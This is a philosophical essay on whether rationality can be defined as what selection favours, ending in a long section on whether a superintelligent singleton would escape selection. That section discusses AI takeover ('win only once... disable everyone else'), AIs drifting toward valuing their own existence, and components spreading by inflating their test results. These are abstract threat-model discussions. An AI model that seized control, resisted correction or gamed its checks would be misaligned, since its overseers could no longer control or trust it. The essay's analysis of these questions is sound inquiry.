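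If the prices fail to reflect a pattern that an efficient strategy can detect, some trader will keep profiting from it, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually reflect the pattern. The original work showed how to build a logical inductor as a market, and Wentworth later showed that every logical inductor behaves like one. This standard defines good reasoning by what survives competition, as the selection-based definition would define good choice. But the standard depends on which traders may compete, and because it rules out only unlimited profits, a reasoner can meet it while making serious mistakes for a very long time. It also applies only to beliefs, so two logical inductors with the same probabilities could still differ on whether to take one box or two.

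## Whether "rational" can mean "favoured by selection"

Natural selection, clever rivals and markets often favour agents who choose well by ordinary standards, though each has exceptions. Someone can accept this and still ask whether being favoured makes a way of choosing rational, as the selection-based definition requires, or whether the two just tend to go together.

### The case for the definition

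Philosophers usually test theories of rationality against intuitions about particular cases. L. Jonathan Cohen defended this method for reasoning in general, arguing that the correct principles are those that best fit people's untutored judgements. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985), Stephen Stich objects that different people may judge by quite different principles, and that the method doesn't settle whose are correct.

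Siding with the majority doesn't help, because the majority can be wrong. Stich describes an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four half-covered cards and asked which ones they had to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The answer is the card whose visible left half has a circle and the card whose visible right half has none. In one group of 128 university students, only five got it right.

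One-boxers and two-boxers have failed to resolve their disagreement for decades because each side finds the other's choice absurd. Defining "rational" as "favoured by selection" would let them ask instead which kind of agent spreads, and they could agree on the answer without sharing intuitions about the boxes.

The definition also explains why rationality matters, because irrational ways of choosing are the ones that become less common relative to others. If being rational only meant obeying a list of axioms, someone who broke one could reasonably ask what they had lost.

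Defining "rational" as "favoured by selection" may even explain why theories of rational choice work for creatures that barely reason. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, asks why the tools of economics often predict other animals' behaviour better than people's. He quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore, who argued that rationality cannot be so crucial if game theory predicts the behaviour of insects, which hardly think at all. A defender of the definition could instead conclude that rationality does not require thinking.

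Stich considers the definition only briefly and rejects it as implausible. He points out that it makes "natural selection favours rational strategies" true by definition, and that it misses the point of the psychologists' experiments, which test whether people break the rules of logic and probability, not whether their habits evolved. If the definition were correct, we could not use the card experiment to judge the students' rationality without also working out how their way of reasoning affected their reproduction.

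A defender can reply that a definition may revise a word instead of reporting how people use it. The chemists who identified water with H<sub>2</sub>O went beyond what people had meant by the word, but their proposal succeeded because it accounted for nearly everything people already knew about water. A selection-based definition would also have to preserve most of what people do with the word "rational", such as judging whether a plan suits its aim and advising one another how to choose.

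### Goals and methods

We normally judge a plan by the goals of the person who makes it, while natural selection depends on descendants, and contraception shows how far these standards can diverge. According to a saying in evolutionary psychology, organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. Selection gave people a desire for sex because acting on it used to produce children. It did not give them an overriding wish for descendants that would lead them to check whether each desire still served that end. Reliable contraception removed the desire's usual effect on reproduction but not the desire itself. A couple who use contraception may be satisfying every desire that evolution gave them.

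*Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility* (Schulz, 2014) examines the idea that fitness and utility are fundamentally the same quantity. Schulz accepts that they often rank options in the same order, since an animal that likes what is good for it tends to do well. But in a species with culture, a taste for something popular or entertaining can spread even if it reduces reproduction.

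Schulz also compares two ways of improving a poor match between an agent and the world. Prairie dogs that face extreme swings in temperature can dig tunnels instead of evolving more tolerance, and most biologists accept this as a way to increase fitness. A person who can't get what they want can also improve the match by no longer wanting it, but most economists and philosophers are suspicious of treating this as successful choice. Selection can favour either pursuing a goal better or swapping it for an easier one, whereas an agent who has the goal usually has reason to do only the first.

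The philosopher Nick Bostrom separates goals from reasoning more sharply in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction and planning. One of his examples is an artificial agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. If the thesis is true, the sand-counter could plan perfectly and still have a goal that selection would eliminate.

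Bostrom also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be excellent at getting what he wants. If agony usually meant injury, selection would remove this indifference to Tuesdays, so the man would be irrational under the definition, as Parfit holds. But the definition would also make the sand-counter and the childless couple irrational, for the same reason.

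A defender can avoid these verdicts by holding goals fixed and letting selection act only on methods. Suppose everyone in an imagined population has goal *g*, and each method gains users in proportion to how well it achieves *g*. Let *V*<sub>g</sub>(*m*, *e*) be how well method *m* achieves the goal in environment *e*, and let *p*(*e*) be the probability of that environment. If the population is large and its members' risks are independent, selection favours the method with the highest value of

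Σ<sub>e</sub> *p*(*e*) *V*<sub>g</sub>(*m*, *e*).

The sand-counter is now rational if it counts well. But the formula contains only a goal, a method and the environments, so "favoured" just means "achieves the goal best on average", and we could reach the same verdict without imagining a population. The proposal then amounts to judging whole methods by their average results, and two-boxers already dispute that we should do this.

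Copying does make a difference when all the users of a method have their good and bad years together. Suppose some teams want to dig as many wells as possible. With a steady method, a team digs 10 wells every year. With a bold method, it digs 24 in a wet year and 1 in a dry one, which averages 12.5 if wet and dry years are equally likely. After ten years, a bold team has about an 83 per cent chance of having dug more wells than a steady one. But if the number of teams using each method were multiplied every year by the number of wells each of them dug, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance that bold teams outnumbered steady ones. Selection therefore favours the steady method, although the bold one is better for the teams' goal, because each year's wells add to a team's total rather than multiply it.

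The two standards agree again when what the agent wants compounds, as wealth does for an investor who reinvests everything for the long run. Otherwise, "favoured" can mean more than "achieves the goal", but only because it includes effects of copying that the agent may have no reason to care about.

Goals and methods can also be hard to separate. Bostrom notes that an agent may benefit from changing its own final goals. For example, an agent that comes to value keeping its promises may gain others' trust if they can verify the change. The imagined selection could allow this method by scoring agents on their original goals, but someone would have to add that rule.

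The problem of goals does not affect the historical claim, since selection could have produced skilled reasoners whatever they now use their skills for. It slightly weakens the evidential view, because a way of choosing may have spread thanks to goals that accompanied it. It is most serious for the definition, which either makes fitness the standard for what agents should want or adds little to the ordinary idea of choosing means well.

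### Specifying the ideal conditions

Even with goals fixed, what selection favours depends on the environment, the rivals and the time span. Anyone who appeals to "idealised" selection has to specify all three.

Changing only the time span can reverse which type selection favours. Suppose a risky type leaves 1 per cent more offspring than a safe type in each generation, but has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of losing all its members at once. If the two start in equal numbers and both can keep growing, the risky type has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving for 1,000 generations, by which time it will outnumber the safe type by about 21,000 to one. Its chance of surviving for ten million generations is only about one in 22,000, and with unlimited time it is certain to die out. Removing the time limit, which may seem a natural idealisation, would therefore mean that no rational agent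 could accept even a tiny recurring risk that would destroy everyone like it.

Rivals matter because a trait's success often depends on how common it is. Suppose pairs of animals compete for food that lets an animal raise 4 more offspring. Two timid animals share it, and a timid animal leaves it all to an aggressive one. Two aggressive animals fight over it, and the loser has 12 fewer offspring because of its injuries. Selection then favours aggression when less than a third of the population is aggressive, and timidity when more than a third is.

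Samir Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* uses such cases to criticise the idea that natural selection works like a rational chooser. Huneman (2020) explains in *Exploring the Conceptual Foundations of Post-Hamiltonian Evolutionary Biology* that ranking traits by fitness assumes a constant environment, which selection itself can change. Genetics can also prevent selection from giving every individual the best combination of genes. For example, animals with one copy of each of two versions of a gene might leave the most offspring, and animals with two copies of the same version a fifth fewer. Selection will then keep both versions equally common. Since each animal inherits one copy at random from each parent, half of every generation will be born with two copies of the same version, however long selection continues.

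One way to specify the conditions without already having an idea of what is rational is to use those in which a species actually evolved, which are a matter of historical fact. The philosopher Ruth Millikan takes this approach to biological functions. She thinks the function of an organ depends on how such organs succeeded in the past, as McKay and Dennett (2009) explain in *The Evolution of Misbelief*. On this view, an immune system that attacks a transplanted heart is working properly, because transplants played no part in its history. A historical standard of rationality would give similarly awkward results in unfamiliar situations. It might count eating as much sugar as possible as rational, because sugar was scarce for our ancestors.

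Daniel Dennett doubts that even the historical facts are independent of assumptions about rationality. *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) describes the intentional stance, in which we predict the behaviour of a person, a chess computer or even a clam by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan attributes to him the view that we also interpret natural design through this stance, which leaves some freedom in deciding what a trait is for. If so, defining rationality by what evolution designed would be circular.

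The selection-based definition can avoid this circularity, because biologists can count descendants without deciding what any trait is for. But in an imagined population, someone has to choose the conditions before there are any descendants to count.

Suppose the defender appeals to what selection favours across a wide range of environments. One of them might contain a demon that kills anyone who uses Bayes' rule. Most people would exclude that environment. The obvious reason is that it punishes good reasoning, but this assumes we already know what good reasoning is. Another reason is that no such demon exists, but then the actual world again determines which environments count. Averaging over all possible environments would exclude none, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

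A more neutral rule would exclude any environment that rewards agents for something other than the effects of their acts. That would remove the demon, but also Newcomb's predictor, who rewards people for what they are disposed to do, so it would settle the argument in favour of two-boxing. A weaker rule could allow rewards for what agents would do but forbid rewards for how they reach their decisions. It would exclude the demon and keep the predictor, so one-boxing could win. Neither rule refers to rationality, but choosing between them settles Newcomb's problem, which selection was supposed to settle.

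The defender's best option is probably to say that a policy is rational only relative to certain environments, certain rivals and a certain period. Biologists treat fitness this way, and the concept is no less useful. But decision theorists could then continue their dispute by arguing about the conditions. The evidential view faces a milder version of the problem, because past success supports a way of choosing only in similar conditions. The historical claim avoids the problem, since it concerns only the conditions that actually existed.

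### False beliefs and cheap shortcuts

Selection may also favour agents who reason badly, though Dennett has been more optimistic. In *True Believers*, he says the intentional stance works so well on people because evolution made them rational, with the beliefs and desires they should have. He adds that this is true but uninformative, because it doesn't explain how the machinery works.

Stich reconstructs the optimistic argument that natural selection favours rational ways of reasoning. Its first premise is that selection favours ways of reasoning that generally produce true beliefs, because true beliefs generally help an organism to cope with its surroundings. Its second is that ways of reasoning that generally produce true beliefs are rational. Stich rejects both premises.

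Stich challenges the idea that selection favours truth by describing experiments in which the psychologist John Garcia and colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour, then made them ill with radiation. After one such illness the rats strongly avoided the flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had eaten in, or food pellets of a particular size. They behaved as if they believed that the flavour would make them ill. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats have nothing to do with distinctive food, in which case most such beliefs would be false. His argument doesn't depend on that guess, since selection could favour the habit even if most of the beliefs it produced were false.

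Suppose a rat falls ill ten times after eating something new, and the food caused the illness only twice. The rat loses 1 unit by avoiding a harmless food and 20 by eating a poisonous one again. If it always blames the food, it is wrong eight times and loses 8 units, whereas if it never does, it is right eight times and loses 40.

On these figures, a rat could avoid the food without having any false beliefs. If it correctly gave each food a 20 per cent chance of being poisonous, it would expect to lose 4 units by eating the food and less than 1 by avoiding it. Stich anticipates the objection that an aversion isn't a belief, and replies that selection could just as well produce a way of reasoning that is usually wrong but right when it matters most. That is possible, but the experiments don't show that selection has produced such a way of reasoning.

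In a later survey, McKay and Dennett look for clearer cases, in which false beliefs were beneficial in themselves. They exclude the cautious policies described above and errors that are only side effects of useful mechanisms. Only positive illusions, such as overrating one's own abilities, meet their conditions. Dennett's later view therefore allows exceptions, though far fewer than Stich's argument might suggest.

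Stich uses the example of a toad to argue against the idea that generally reliable reasoning is rational. The toad learns from a single experience to avoid a noxious kind of millipede, but it will swallow metal pellets rolled past it until it is full of them. Its way of choosing food usually works, though Stich doubts that this method is appropriate for pellets. He accepts that "rational" may be an odd word for a toad, so he turns to people, who also use shortcuts in situations that don't suit them.

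For instance, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when someone seemed unlikely to be a lawyer but likely to be a Republican, people judged that person moderately likely to be a Republican lawyer. But nobody can be more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer, because every Republican lawyer is a lawyer. The psychologists think people judge each likelihood by how well the person fits a stereotype, and then average the two. If the two likelihoods are 10 and 90 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, but the correct answer cannot be above 10 per cent.

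A defender of the definition can partly justify shortcuts. Thinking takes time and energy, which affect an animal's success but do not appear in the axioms of probability. People also reason better about familiar matters. In one experiment, 22 of 24 people solved the card problem when it was about whether sealed envelopes had the right stamp. A standard that accounts for the time and energy spent thinking may be fairer to real agents than one that requires them to calculate everything.

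It is less clear how such a standard would treat science. The philosopher Elliott Sober (1981), in *The Evolution of Rationality*, asks how natural selection could have produced the mental operations behind scientific theorising, which seem to have been neither used nor useful "in the cave". If selection did not favour them, it is hard to see how rationality could be an adaptation. Perhaps selection favoured a general ability to learn, and science is a by-product. The general ability would then be rational under the definition, but its scientific use would not, unless the idealised environments rewarded it. Adding laboratories to those environments so that science counts as rational would again mean choosing them to suit a prior idea of good reasoning.

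Stich's examples count directly against the historical claim, since they suggest that selection produced agents who were less rational than optimists suppose. They also weaken the evidential view, because a way of forming beliefs can spread without being accurate. But they cannot refute the definition by themselves, because its defender can insist that beneficial overconfidence is rational, though this separates rational belief from any concern for truth.

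### From "favoured" to "ought"

The remaining difficulty is that selection can favour a choice that no one should make. Okasha takes this up in his book by asking whether biology can explain rationality in its own terms. In a review of the book, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Wilson lists six areas where rationality and adaptation might diverge: cooperation, fairness, trust, circular preferences, risk, and choices over time. Okasha finds a possible response in each. Jonathan Birch writes in another review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution, by Samir Okasha*, that many of the conflicts disappear if one redescribes the options, refines the rule of rationality or chooses a better utility function. For example, an animal that seems irrationally generous may value its relatives' welfare. But Okasha thinks the conflict can be real where selection distinguishes shared risks from individual ones,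 as in bet-hedging.

He therefore concludes that fitness and utility have similar roles in their theories, and that what is adaptive is often rational, but that neither idea reduces to the other. Huneman quotes his warning that biologists should not regard the comparison of organisms to rational agents as "a definitional truth", even when selection has optimised the organisms' behaviour.

Someone who already accepts the selection-based definition could resist this conclusion by saying, as William Cooper was prepared to, that standard decision theory is wrong wherever it conflicts with what selection favours. To answer them, a critic has to show that being favoured by selection is the wrong kind of fact to determine what an agent should do.

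Conflicts between genes and organisms help to show this. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the structures that supply a cell's energy) prevent the plant from making pollen. A plant usually passes on its mitochondria through its seeds, not its pollen, so these genes can spread if a plant without pollen makes more seeds. Selection then favours the genes even though the loss of pollen may reduce the plant's total reproductive success. Birch interprets the conflict over shared risks in a similar way. He compares the gene to an investor who persuades several companies to move abroad so that they won't all suffer from the same national crisis. Moving is expensive for each company, and the benefit to the investor's portfolio doesn't give any one of them a reason to go.

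A trait's function doesn't supply the missing reason either. On Millikan's account, an immune system that rejects a donor heart is doing what it is supposed to do, in the sense that it is doing what immune systems were selected for, but the patient still has strong reason to take drugs that prevent the rejection.

A naturalist, who thinks that facts about reasons must ultimately be facts about the natural world, can say that reasons come from what agents want. *‘Is’ and ‘Ought’ and Rationality*, a LessWrong post, considers this view using the example of someone who wants to eat an apple and therefore, other things being equal, ought to eat it. The post objects that wants are not obviously natural facts either. For example, Dennett's basic rule for working out what a creature wants is to attribute the desires it *ought* to have. The explanation then already relies on an "ought" before deriving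 one from the creature's wants.

The naturalist might find another account of wanting, perhaps in terms of what moves a creature to act and what makes it stop. But such an account would support instrumental rationality more than the selection-based definition. Selection may explain why people want what they want, but if reasons come from wants, the patient should take the drugs because he wants to live, and the childless couple have no reason to want children just because selection favours people who do.

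A defender of the definition could give up the "ought" and use "rational" as biologists do, just to describe what selection favours. This would be consistent, but one-boxers and two-boxers would still want to know which choice to make. Neither the historical claim nor the evidential view assumes that being favoured by selection itself creates reasons. For instance, someone who wants money and learns that a way of choosing has repeatedly made people like them richer has a reason to try it, because they want money.

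## Whether a superintelligent agent would escape selection

The readers who objected to Ebtekar's proposal expected a superintelligence to have no rivals, and thought natural selection could not act on an agent without rivals. Such an agent could still change, have accidents and contain parts that compete with one another. To decide whether it has escaped selection, we need to distinguish selection from everything else that can alter or damage it.

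### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published a suitable equation in 1970. Suppose that each member of a population has a trait with value *z* and leaves *w* offspring or copies, which differ from it by Δ*z* on average. Let *W* be the average number of offspring, and Δ*Z* the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. Then

*W* Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

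The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if members with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The last term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

For example, four AI systems each spend some of their resources on making paperclips. Two spend 10 per cent and make three copies each, and the other two spend 30 per cent and make one copy each. All four then shut down. Because of a fault in the copying process, every copy spends 2 percentage points more than its original. The covariance is −10 points, the last term is 4, and *W* is 2, so average spending changes by (−10 + 4)/2 = −3 points, from 20 to 17 per cent. Selection alone would have lowered it to 15 per cent, and the copying fault raised it by 2 points.

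If there is only one system, its trait and its number of copies are the population averages. Nothing varies, so the covariance is zero. If the system's spending falls from 30 to 10 per cent, the last term accounts for the whole change. The change may have come from the system rewriting itself or from a fault corrupting its memory, but it did not come from selection.

This result depends on what we count as a member of the population, which may be unclear for software. Anthony Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, imagines three AIs called Alice, Bob and Carol, who share five computers and exchange improved components until they are practically the same AI. Then Alice keeps a new component to herself. Bob and Carol retaliate and eventually take over her hardware, while one of the computers is cut off for a time and develops into a new AI called Dave. We would struggle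 to count the AIs at each stage, but we could still apply the Price equation to their components.

The same applies inside a single agent, so having no rivals rules out selection between agents but not selection within one. Suppose that a superintelligence runs 1,000 equal processes, and that the computing time used by ten of them and their copies grows by 1 per cent a day relative to the rest. After 462 days, those ten and their copies will use more than half of the agent's computing time. The covariance at the level of whole agents is zero, but selection among the processes has changed the agent's character.

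### Rivals that differ too little

An agent can also have rivals and yet be almost free of selection, because luck affects which variants spread. Biologists call changes due to luck drift. In a standard model, a population has *N* places, and each generation fills them by drawing parents at random, with chances proportional to fitness. A new variant that is no better or worse than the others has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over. If its fitness is higher by a small fraction *s*, its chance is about

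(1 − e<sup>−2*s*</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−2*Ns*</sup>).

Suppose ten superintelligences share a galaxy, and one of them adopts a policy that makes it 1 per cent fitter. The policy has about a 10.9 per cent chance of taking over. If it made its user 1 per cent less fit, the chance would still be 9.1 per cent. In a population of 10,000, the fitter policy would have about a 2 per cent chance and the less fit one almost none. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs luck only when the population size multiplied by the fitness difference (*Ns*) is well above 1, so a few evenly matched superintelligences could keep inferior policies for a very long time.

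Selection also needs repeated rounds of copying. A commenter on Berglas's post points out that a newly built AI has not yet been through selection and could do almost anything. Another adds that an AI could evolve much faster than any animal if it kept testing slightly altered copies of itself and releasing the best ones.

### What a singleton would need

An agency without rivals is usually called a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it controls major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, as could a democratic world republic or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. A government of the whole Earth would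 not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A singleton can contain billions of separate agents, so it is not necessarily a population of one. To be completely free of selection, it would need to have no rivals within reach, copy itself faithfully, and control its parts and successors.

Faithful copying is probably the easiest of these. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests encrypting the control systems of self-replicating machines, so that a random change would almost certainly destroy a copy instead of altering it. A digital mind could also compare each copy with the original several times before running it. Suppose one copy in a million contains an error, and each check independently misses one error in a thousand. If a singleton checked each copy three times, it could make a trillion copies with about a 0.1 per cent chance that any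 contained an undetected error.

Controlling parts and successors is harder because new variants can arise without copying errors. Bostrom notes that growth, learning and new combinations of mental modules can all change an agent's character in unforeseen ways. Preventing this completely might require a static society that bans experiments and self-improvement, which he thinks undesirable in itself.

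He prefers a singleton that changes which types succeed. He worries that competition may eliminate agents who spend time on love, art or friendship, in favour of agents who only work. Suppose that the agents who only work double their wealth every year, while the others grow theirs by 80 per cent. If the singleton takes a tenth of the workers' wealth at the end of each year, both types will grow by 80 per cent. The covariance between constant work and growth is then zero, and a higher tax would make it negative. Selection could continue among the singleton's inhabitants, but the singleton would decide which types succeeded.

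Bostrom argues that only a singleton could keep up such a policy, because it has no competitors to overtake it. If a country taxed its most productive members to protect the rest, neighbours without the tax would outgrow it, and selection would return at the level of countries.

In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Political units had been growing for thousands of years, from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. He thought better surveillance might make a singleton permanently stable, though wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish. Would-be singletons may also meet resistance. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge remarks that when someone is taking over, everyone else bands together to beat them. That can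 work only if the others notice in time and are still strong enough to win.

### Competition among copies and parts

Berglas concedes that natural selection would no longer apply to a single AI without competitors. But he doubts this would last, because any part of the AI that began to improve itself would come to dominate the rest.

One of Berglas's examples is a theorem prover, a component that finds mathematical proofs. When a better one becomes available, the AI installs it and stops using the old one, which Berglas describes as the old component's death. This is selection among components, but the AI does the selecting, as a pigeon breeder does with birds, and a component spreads by being useful to it. Such selection serves the AI's goals, and would threaten them only if a component could spread without being useful, for instance by producing inflated test results. One commenter on the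 post expects this to happen, predicting that an AI will come to consist of the components that best promote themselves.

In *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, 2023), Wolf Tivy argues more broadly that minds and states are united only while they act together against outside resistance, and that they soon fall back into disunity when it ends. A singleton has no external enemy, so its military branches, intelligence agencies, industries and cities would compete for independence from one another. Agreement on ultimate values would not prevent this, because their practical interests would still conflict.

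Tivy adds that some strategic questions are too complicated to answer by reasoning alone. A superintelligence unsure whether to rely on heavy industry or self-replicating nanotechnology may have to build both and compare them. The two systems will then compete for the same space and materials, and each will have its own managers and plans.

Conflict between departments counts as selection only if departments that behave in a certain way grow or found new ones, and the new ones behave in the same way. Tivy's factions might well meet this condition, since he expects wars between them to destroy any values that do not help a faction survive and win. But his evidence comes from human minds and institutions. People bring their own interests to any department they join, whereas a superintelligence might be able to design departments whose members have no interests of their own.

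Tivy also points out that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent many years looking, without success, for designs that would provably keep their goals and cooperate with their own copies. He connects their failure with results in mathematical logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. He calls the connection suggestive, and a stronger claim would be hard to defend. Engineers can make a bridge extremely unlikely to collapse without being able to prove that it will stand, and a superintelligence might achieve similar confidence about its parts.

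A capable agent could also foresee competition among its parts and suppress it. In the example of the 1,000 processes, if the agent restored every process's original share of computing time every 30 days, the ten fast-growing processes would never use more than about 1.3 per cent of the total.

The human body is a partial precedent. Its tens of trillions of cells could compete with one another, but most divide only when they receive the right signals. The immune system even uses competition among cells to produce better antibodies. Cancer shows that this control can fail, and a superintelligence's checks could fail too. If they missed some fast-growing processes, selection would favour the ones that were hardest to detect.

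Even an AI that starts without such safeguards may acquire them. A commenter on Berglas's post argues that an AI's values will drift until it arrives at values that guard against further drift. If each revision has a 5 per cent chance of changing the AI's values, and one change in ten produces an AI that protects its values perfectly, the AI will reach that state after 200 revisions on average. Its chance of still drifting after 1,000 is below 1 per cent. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* (2024) makes the related point that, in a mind that keeps changing, whatever determines the mind's goals can last only if something about it makes it last.

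This process resembles selection, because the only goals that remain are those that lead the mind to protect them. But there is only one mind at any time, so all the change is in the last term of the Price equation. Another commenter replied that the AI would drift towards valuing its own existence, because the AIs that exist will be those that are best at existing. That argument works only if there are several AIs to select from.

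### Rivals from outside

Selection is easiest to recognise when there are several superintelligences. Berglas imagines a number of them that all make paperclips, until an error causes one to lose that goal. Its only remaining goal is to exist, which he considers the ultimate goal of every agent. Because it no longer uses resources to make paperclips, it outgrows the others and eventually displaces them. If it doubles its resources every year while the others grow theirs by 95 per cent, and it starts with 1 per cent of the total, it will have more than half after 182 years.

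In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument. The essay claims that among agents that improve themselves and compete in rich environments, selection favours those whose goals lead directly to greater intelligence, better models of the world and more options. On this view, a goal like making paperclips is a burden. "Paperclip" is a rough human label for pieces of bent wire, and the agent has to keep translating it into new terms as its understanding of physics changes. The agent also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more competitive but weaken its attachment to paperclips.

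One commenter doubts that competition favours intelligence so generally. Ants are very successful without it, and small programs that copy themselves using few resources, mutate quickly and take useful mechanisms from competitors might defeat much cleverer agents by being fast, numerous and varied. The author replied that ants do not compete with us for control of the future, and that if they did, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

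The usual reply to arguments like Berglas's is that almost any goal gives an agent reason to pursue useful means. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and can double its resources every year, it can make 1,024 times as many by waiting ten years. It should therefore make none for now and grow as fast as a rival that cares only about growth. An AI that strongly preferred paperclips today to paperclips later would still fall behind because of its impatience, as in the market models, not because it wanted paperclips. lumpenspace accepts that an AI that put off making paperclips would gather knowledge and resources, but doubts that its goal would survive the changes it went through in the meantime.

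The disagreement then concerns how much of its resources an agent must use to keep its goal. An agent that cares about its successors' goals has to check those goals before handing over power, while an agent that is content with any powerful successor can skip the checks. Suppose that both start with equal resources and would double them every year, but that checking takes 1 per cent of the careful agent's resources each year. After 1,000 years, the careless agent will have about 23,000 times as much. If the careful agent instead uses half of its resources once to develop a method of checking that needs no further resources, the careless agent will always have twice as much.

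Those who expect goals to become stable think a superintelligence might have to work out how to preserve its goals only once. It could then check each successor using a tiny fraction of the energy it collects from a star. Their opponents answer that the problem would keep getting harder, because each successor would be more capable and harder to understand than the last. No one yet knows which side is right.

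Selection would not favour complete carelessness either, because an agent whose successors are nothing like it does not pass on its traits. The best amount of care probably depends on the circumstances. For example, an agent that sends out poorly checked copies at once may gain more than one that delays to perfect them while there is unclaimed territory, but haste brings less benefit once others have claimed it all.

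These arguments apply only while an agent has rivals. lumpenspace considers this the strongest objection to the essay's view, because an AI with a crude goal might need to win only once if winning let it disable everyone else. An agent whose advantage would take 182 years to prevail would lose to one that took control in five.

### Hazards without rivals

Lumpenspace thinks a singleton would face pressure to become more intelligent even after its victory. It would still have to repair itself, manage the solar system, police its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully model, all of which take intelligence.

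In the comments, the author defends a weaker notion, the "Lonelyton", a world order in which a single highest-level agency effectively controls its domain but is not assumed to be eternal or unchanging. The author's examples include Rome, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire, each within its own smaller world. The British Empire was very inventive at its height and helped produce the Industrial Revolution, but it later stagnated and dissolved, and its parts continued the struggle. On this view, a Lonelyton either becomes ever more intelligent or decays until selection resumes among its parts.

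The empires are weak evidence about an agent without rivals, because all of them had neighbours and subjects who could organise against them. None of them was a singleton under Bostrom's definition. They also depended on human rulers, who grew old and could not copy themselves.

More importantly, a difficult environment can make mistakes harmful without causing selection. Suppose a lone superintelligence misjudges the path of an asteroid and loses a tenth of its factories. This loss is not selection, because no variant has become more common relative to another. If the superintelligence then improves its forecasts to avoid further losses, it has changed itself for its own reasons. A worse mistake might destroy it, but that would not be selection either, because no variant would remain to be favoured.

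Physical hazards could cause selection if there were many singletons too far apart to affect one another. Suppose 500 careful singletons each have a 99 per cent chance of surviving any given billion years, and 500 careless ones each have a 90 per cent chance. After ten billion years, we would expect about 452 careful and 174 careless singletons to remain, raising the careful share from 50 to about 72 per cent. The covariance between care and survival is positive even though these singletons never compete or reproduce. However, such selection can only remove existing variants, not build up improvements over generations the way natural selection does.

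Physics could also bring selection back by weakening a singleton's control over its parts. Even the nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away. If a copy of the superintelligence lived there, and some of its processes took over in 462 days, the news would reach the original more than four years after the takeover. The copy would have to police itself, and the original would have to be confident that it would do so before sending it. The distance would give variants time to spread before the original could intervene, though it would not itself select among them.

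### What each side would have to show

lumpenspace presents the essay as an attack on a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as independent. Several commenters replied that it does not affect the thesis. They understand the thesis as a claim about which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design, and one of them called it trivially true that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The author grants that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, and disputes only that realistic training, self-modification and competition would tend to produce one.

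The commenters are right that these claims are separate, which matters for whether a superintelligence would escape selection. Even if someone could design a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips, selection might not spare it. And even if selection would eliminate it wherever it had rivals, it would not follow that anything would eliminate it once it was alone.

Another critic objects to the essay's suggestion that a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep a goal after noticing that it was an accident of training. People know that evolution gave them their values, and they still care about the same things. The essay's arguments about selection and computing costs give an agent no reason to reject a goal merely because of where it came from. If a lone superintelligence did abandon its goal on reflection, it would again be changing itself, not being changed by selection.

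Anyone who argues that selection would continue therefore has to identify variants that pass on their differences and show that those differences affect success enough to outweigh luck. If the variants are parts of a singleton, the argument also has to include a reason why the singleton could not detect and stop them. lumpenspace names several findings that would count against the essay, such as AI systems that preserve their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or rigid agents that regularly defeat agents optimising for intelligence. Such findings would be evidence about goals, but much weaker evidence about whether a singleton could control its copies and parts.

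Showing that a superintelligence would be extremely powerful does not show that it would escape selection permanently. Suppose that in every century a singleton has one chance in 10,000 of losing control of its parts. It would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years, but it would be certain to fail eventually. If it could halve the risk every century, its total risk would never exceed one in 5,000. Permanent escape therefore requires the risk to keep falling fast enough, while the claim that selection always returns requires that some of the risk can never be removed. A temporary escape is much easier, and one that lasted hundreds of thousands of years would be enough to raise Ebtekar's question about what rationality would mean for such an agent.

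## What the definition says about an agent that has escaped selection

Suppose a singleton has escaped all selection, both from outside and among its own parts. It can use its resources for telescopes, gardens or libraries. It prefers telescopes to gardens, gardens to libraries, and libraries to telescopes. Since it always prefers another use to the current one, it keeps converting everything it owns from one use to the next. Each conversion wastes 1 per cent of its resources.

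Most people would call this singleton irrational. A defender of the selection-based definition can agree only if selection does not favour it, and that depends on whether "favour" refers to selection that is acting now, selection that acted in the past, or selection that would act if the agent had rivals.

### The present-tense reading

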